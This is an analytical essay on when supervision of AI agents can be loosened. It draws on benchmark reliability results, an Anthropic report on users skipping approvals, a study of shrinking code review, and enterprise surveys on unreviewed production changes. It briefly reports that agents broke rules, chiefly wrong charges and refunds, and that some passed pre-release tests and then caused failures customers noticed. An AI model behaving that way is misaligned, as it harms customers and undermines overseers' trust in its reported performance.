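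The paper first appeared in February 2026 with 14 models. The updated version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over the 24 months to mid-2026. Each attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and handling files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench (the other 24 had faults). The researchers ran every task five times under identical conditions. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, with changed data formats, and with tools that failed 20 percent of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

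Success rates rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because a rare disaster would barely change it.

The separate measures showed different trends. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many still did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Agents that could solve a task often did so on only some attempts, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

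Calibration improved noticeably, but this doesn't help much with routing. An agent that is right on 97 percent of invoices and reports 97 percent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't use its confidence to choose which invoices to check. Routing depends on discrimination, which is 0.5 for an agent whose confidence is no better than chance at separating correct work from incorrect work, and 1 if its confidence is always higher on correct work. The agent that marked 100 invoices as doubtful would score about 0.76. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. In the February version, most models were no better than chance on one of the two tests.

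The overall score probably understates the progress that matters to a supervisor. Two ninths of it depends on whether the agent takes the same actions and uses the same resources each time, which doesn't affect whether an invoice is correct. Another two ninths comes from robustness to faults and format changes, where most models have little room left to improve. The sample of 26 airline tasks is also small. The poor results for discrimination on GAIA are more worrying for the company, because without discrimination the clerks have to review either every invoice or a random sample.

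### The case for three to five nines

Rabanser and colleagues think that when an agent works alone and the stakes are high, it must succeed 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time before the nature of its failures stops mattering. In such cases, they reject the objection that users might tolerate unpredictable failures from an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach the higher rates.

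We can use the review rule to estimate what stakes would justify those numbers. If a review costs $2 and catches 70 percent of errors, 99.9 percent is the break-even success rate when an error costs about $2,900. For 99.999 percent, an error would have to cost about $286,000. Few invoice errors would cost that much, but deleting a customer database could.

They set a much lower bar for agents that assist a person. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system.

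The word "unpredictably" is important, because a tool that is right 90 percent of the time can be very useful if its failures are obvious. For example, a program that copies prices from web pages might return a blank for a tenth of them. Someone can fill in the blanks by hand and still avoid most of the work.

Suppose one invoice agent has a 90 percent success rate but stops and reports every invoice it can't finish correctly. Clerks process the 100 reported invoices by hand at 15 minutes each, which takes 25 hours a day, and no wrong invoices get through. A second agent has a 97 percent success rate but doesn't report its errors. Clerks spend 50 hours a day reviewing all its invoices and another five redoing the 21 wrong ones they catch, and nine wrong invoices still reach suppliers. The first agent needs less than half as much staff time, despite its lower success rate.

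But even obvious failures require someone to be available to deal with them, so going from a few interventions to none saves more than the hours spent intervening. The problem is worse when tools run in sequence, because each stop delays the tools after it.

Real agents are somewhere between these two examples, because the accounting system rejects some of their mistakes and accepts others.

### Where supervision is already loosening

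Many programmers began supervising AI agents more lightly before the agents reached 97 percent reliability. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in mid-2026 started in a mode that skips approvals, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. At the time, the best agents succeeded on about 80 percent of METR's three-hour software tasks.

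Users seem to supervise less mainly because they gain experience, rather than because of particular models. The longest uninterrupted runs roughly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, and jc-aiwiki, summarising Anthropic's data, notes that the rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic describes this as users steadily building trust, but adds that some may just have been changing a default they disliked.

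The review rule helps explain why lighter supervision can make sense at such low success rates. Tests catch many programming errors, and developers can usually undo a bad change before it reaches a customer, so L is small. Each interruption makes a skilled person stop work, so c is large.

Supervision in a company can also loosen because there is too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, about 90 percent of code changes carried the firm's label for AI-written work. The number of changes had tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

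The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written reviewer comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automatic review grew from 19 to 84 percent of changes. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

That is some evidence that the lost reviews had been catching few problems, or that the automatic ones replaced them well. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and don't show how easy the code will be to maintain. AI-written changes also received about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, so the remaining reviewers had not all become careless. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, had found comments declining.

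### Where people are keeping control

Some companies have recently become more cautious. In VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 56 percent of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said their organisations let the agents make some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that the figure was 75 percent in July. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

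The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 at organisations with autonomous agents. The July survey covered 108 enterprises, according to Renascence. A 19-point drop would be unlikely to occur by chance alone in random samples of that size, but both surveys used volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members, and the two groups were different people. The share of respondents who were final decision-makers on AI purchases rose from 44 percent in July to 53 percent in August. The drop among them was even larger, from 88 to 61 percent, so the change in the mix doesn't explain the overall drop.

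VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reported that the figure was two thirds in the June survey of 157 enterprises. It went from about 67 to 75 to 56 percent in three months, which is too unsteady to show a trend. The figure also counts both organisations that already allow unreviewed changes and those still working towards it. In August, 32 percent of organisations with agents already allowed them, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and another 24 percent were working towards it.

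Respondents had reason to hesitate, because 61 percent of those whose organisations test agents before release had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed. The figure was 49 percent in July. For these companies the tests had overstated the success rate, p, and a company that uses an inflated rate in the review rule will stop reviewing too early.

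None of these surveys included a question about how often the agents succeed, so they can't show whether companies were applying a threshold. They do show that managers trust agents more with some kinds of work than with others. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, described by Fortune (2025), 6 percent fully trusted agents to run core business processes alone, while 43 percent trusted them only with limited or routine tasks. Amazon's cloud division and a company that sells automation software sponsored that survey.

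Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, gives two examples of work where people still decide. At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, and engineers review the results. At DBS Bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, but people are responsible for the final analysis. Lorica gives no success rate for either example. However, L for a bad loan or a faulty grid plan could be thousands of times the cost of a review, and the rule would then favour keeping the reviewer even at success rates well above 97 percent.

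Transport offers clearer examples of people supervising very reliable systems. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and airliners still carry pilots. Waymo has a low crash rate on surface streets, but it has people behind the wheel again for its freeway tests.

Companies may also keep a reviewer for reasons other than catching errors. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites research by DORA, a group that studies software teams, which found that approval by outside boards did not reduce the rate of failed changes. It also cites Ben Green, who in 2022 examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms and argued that such oversight can shift the blame to whoever clicked "approve". A bank, for example, may want a named person to be responsible for every credit decision, even if that person almost never changes one.
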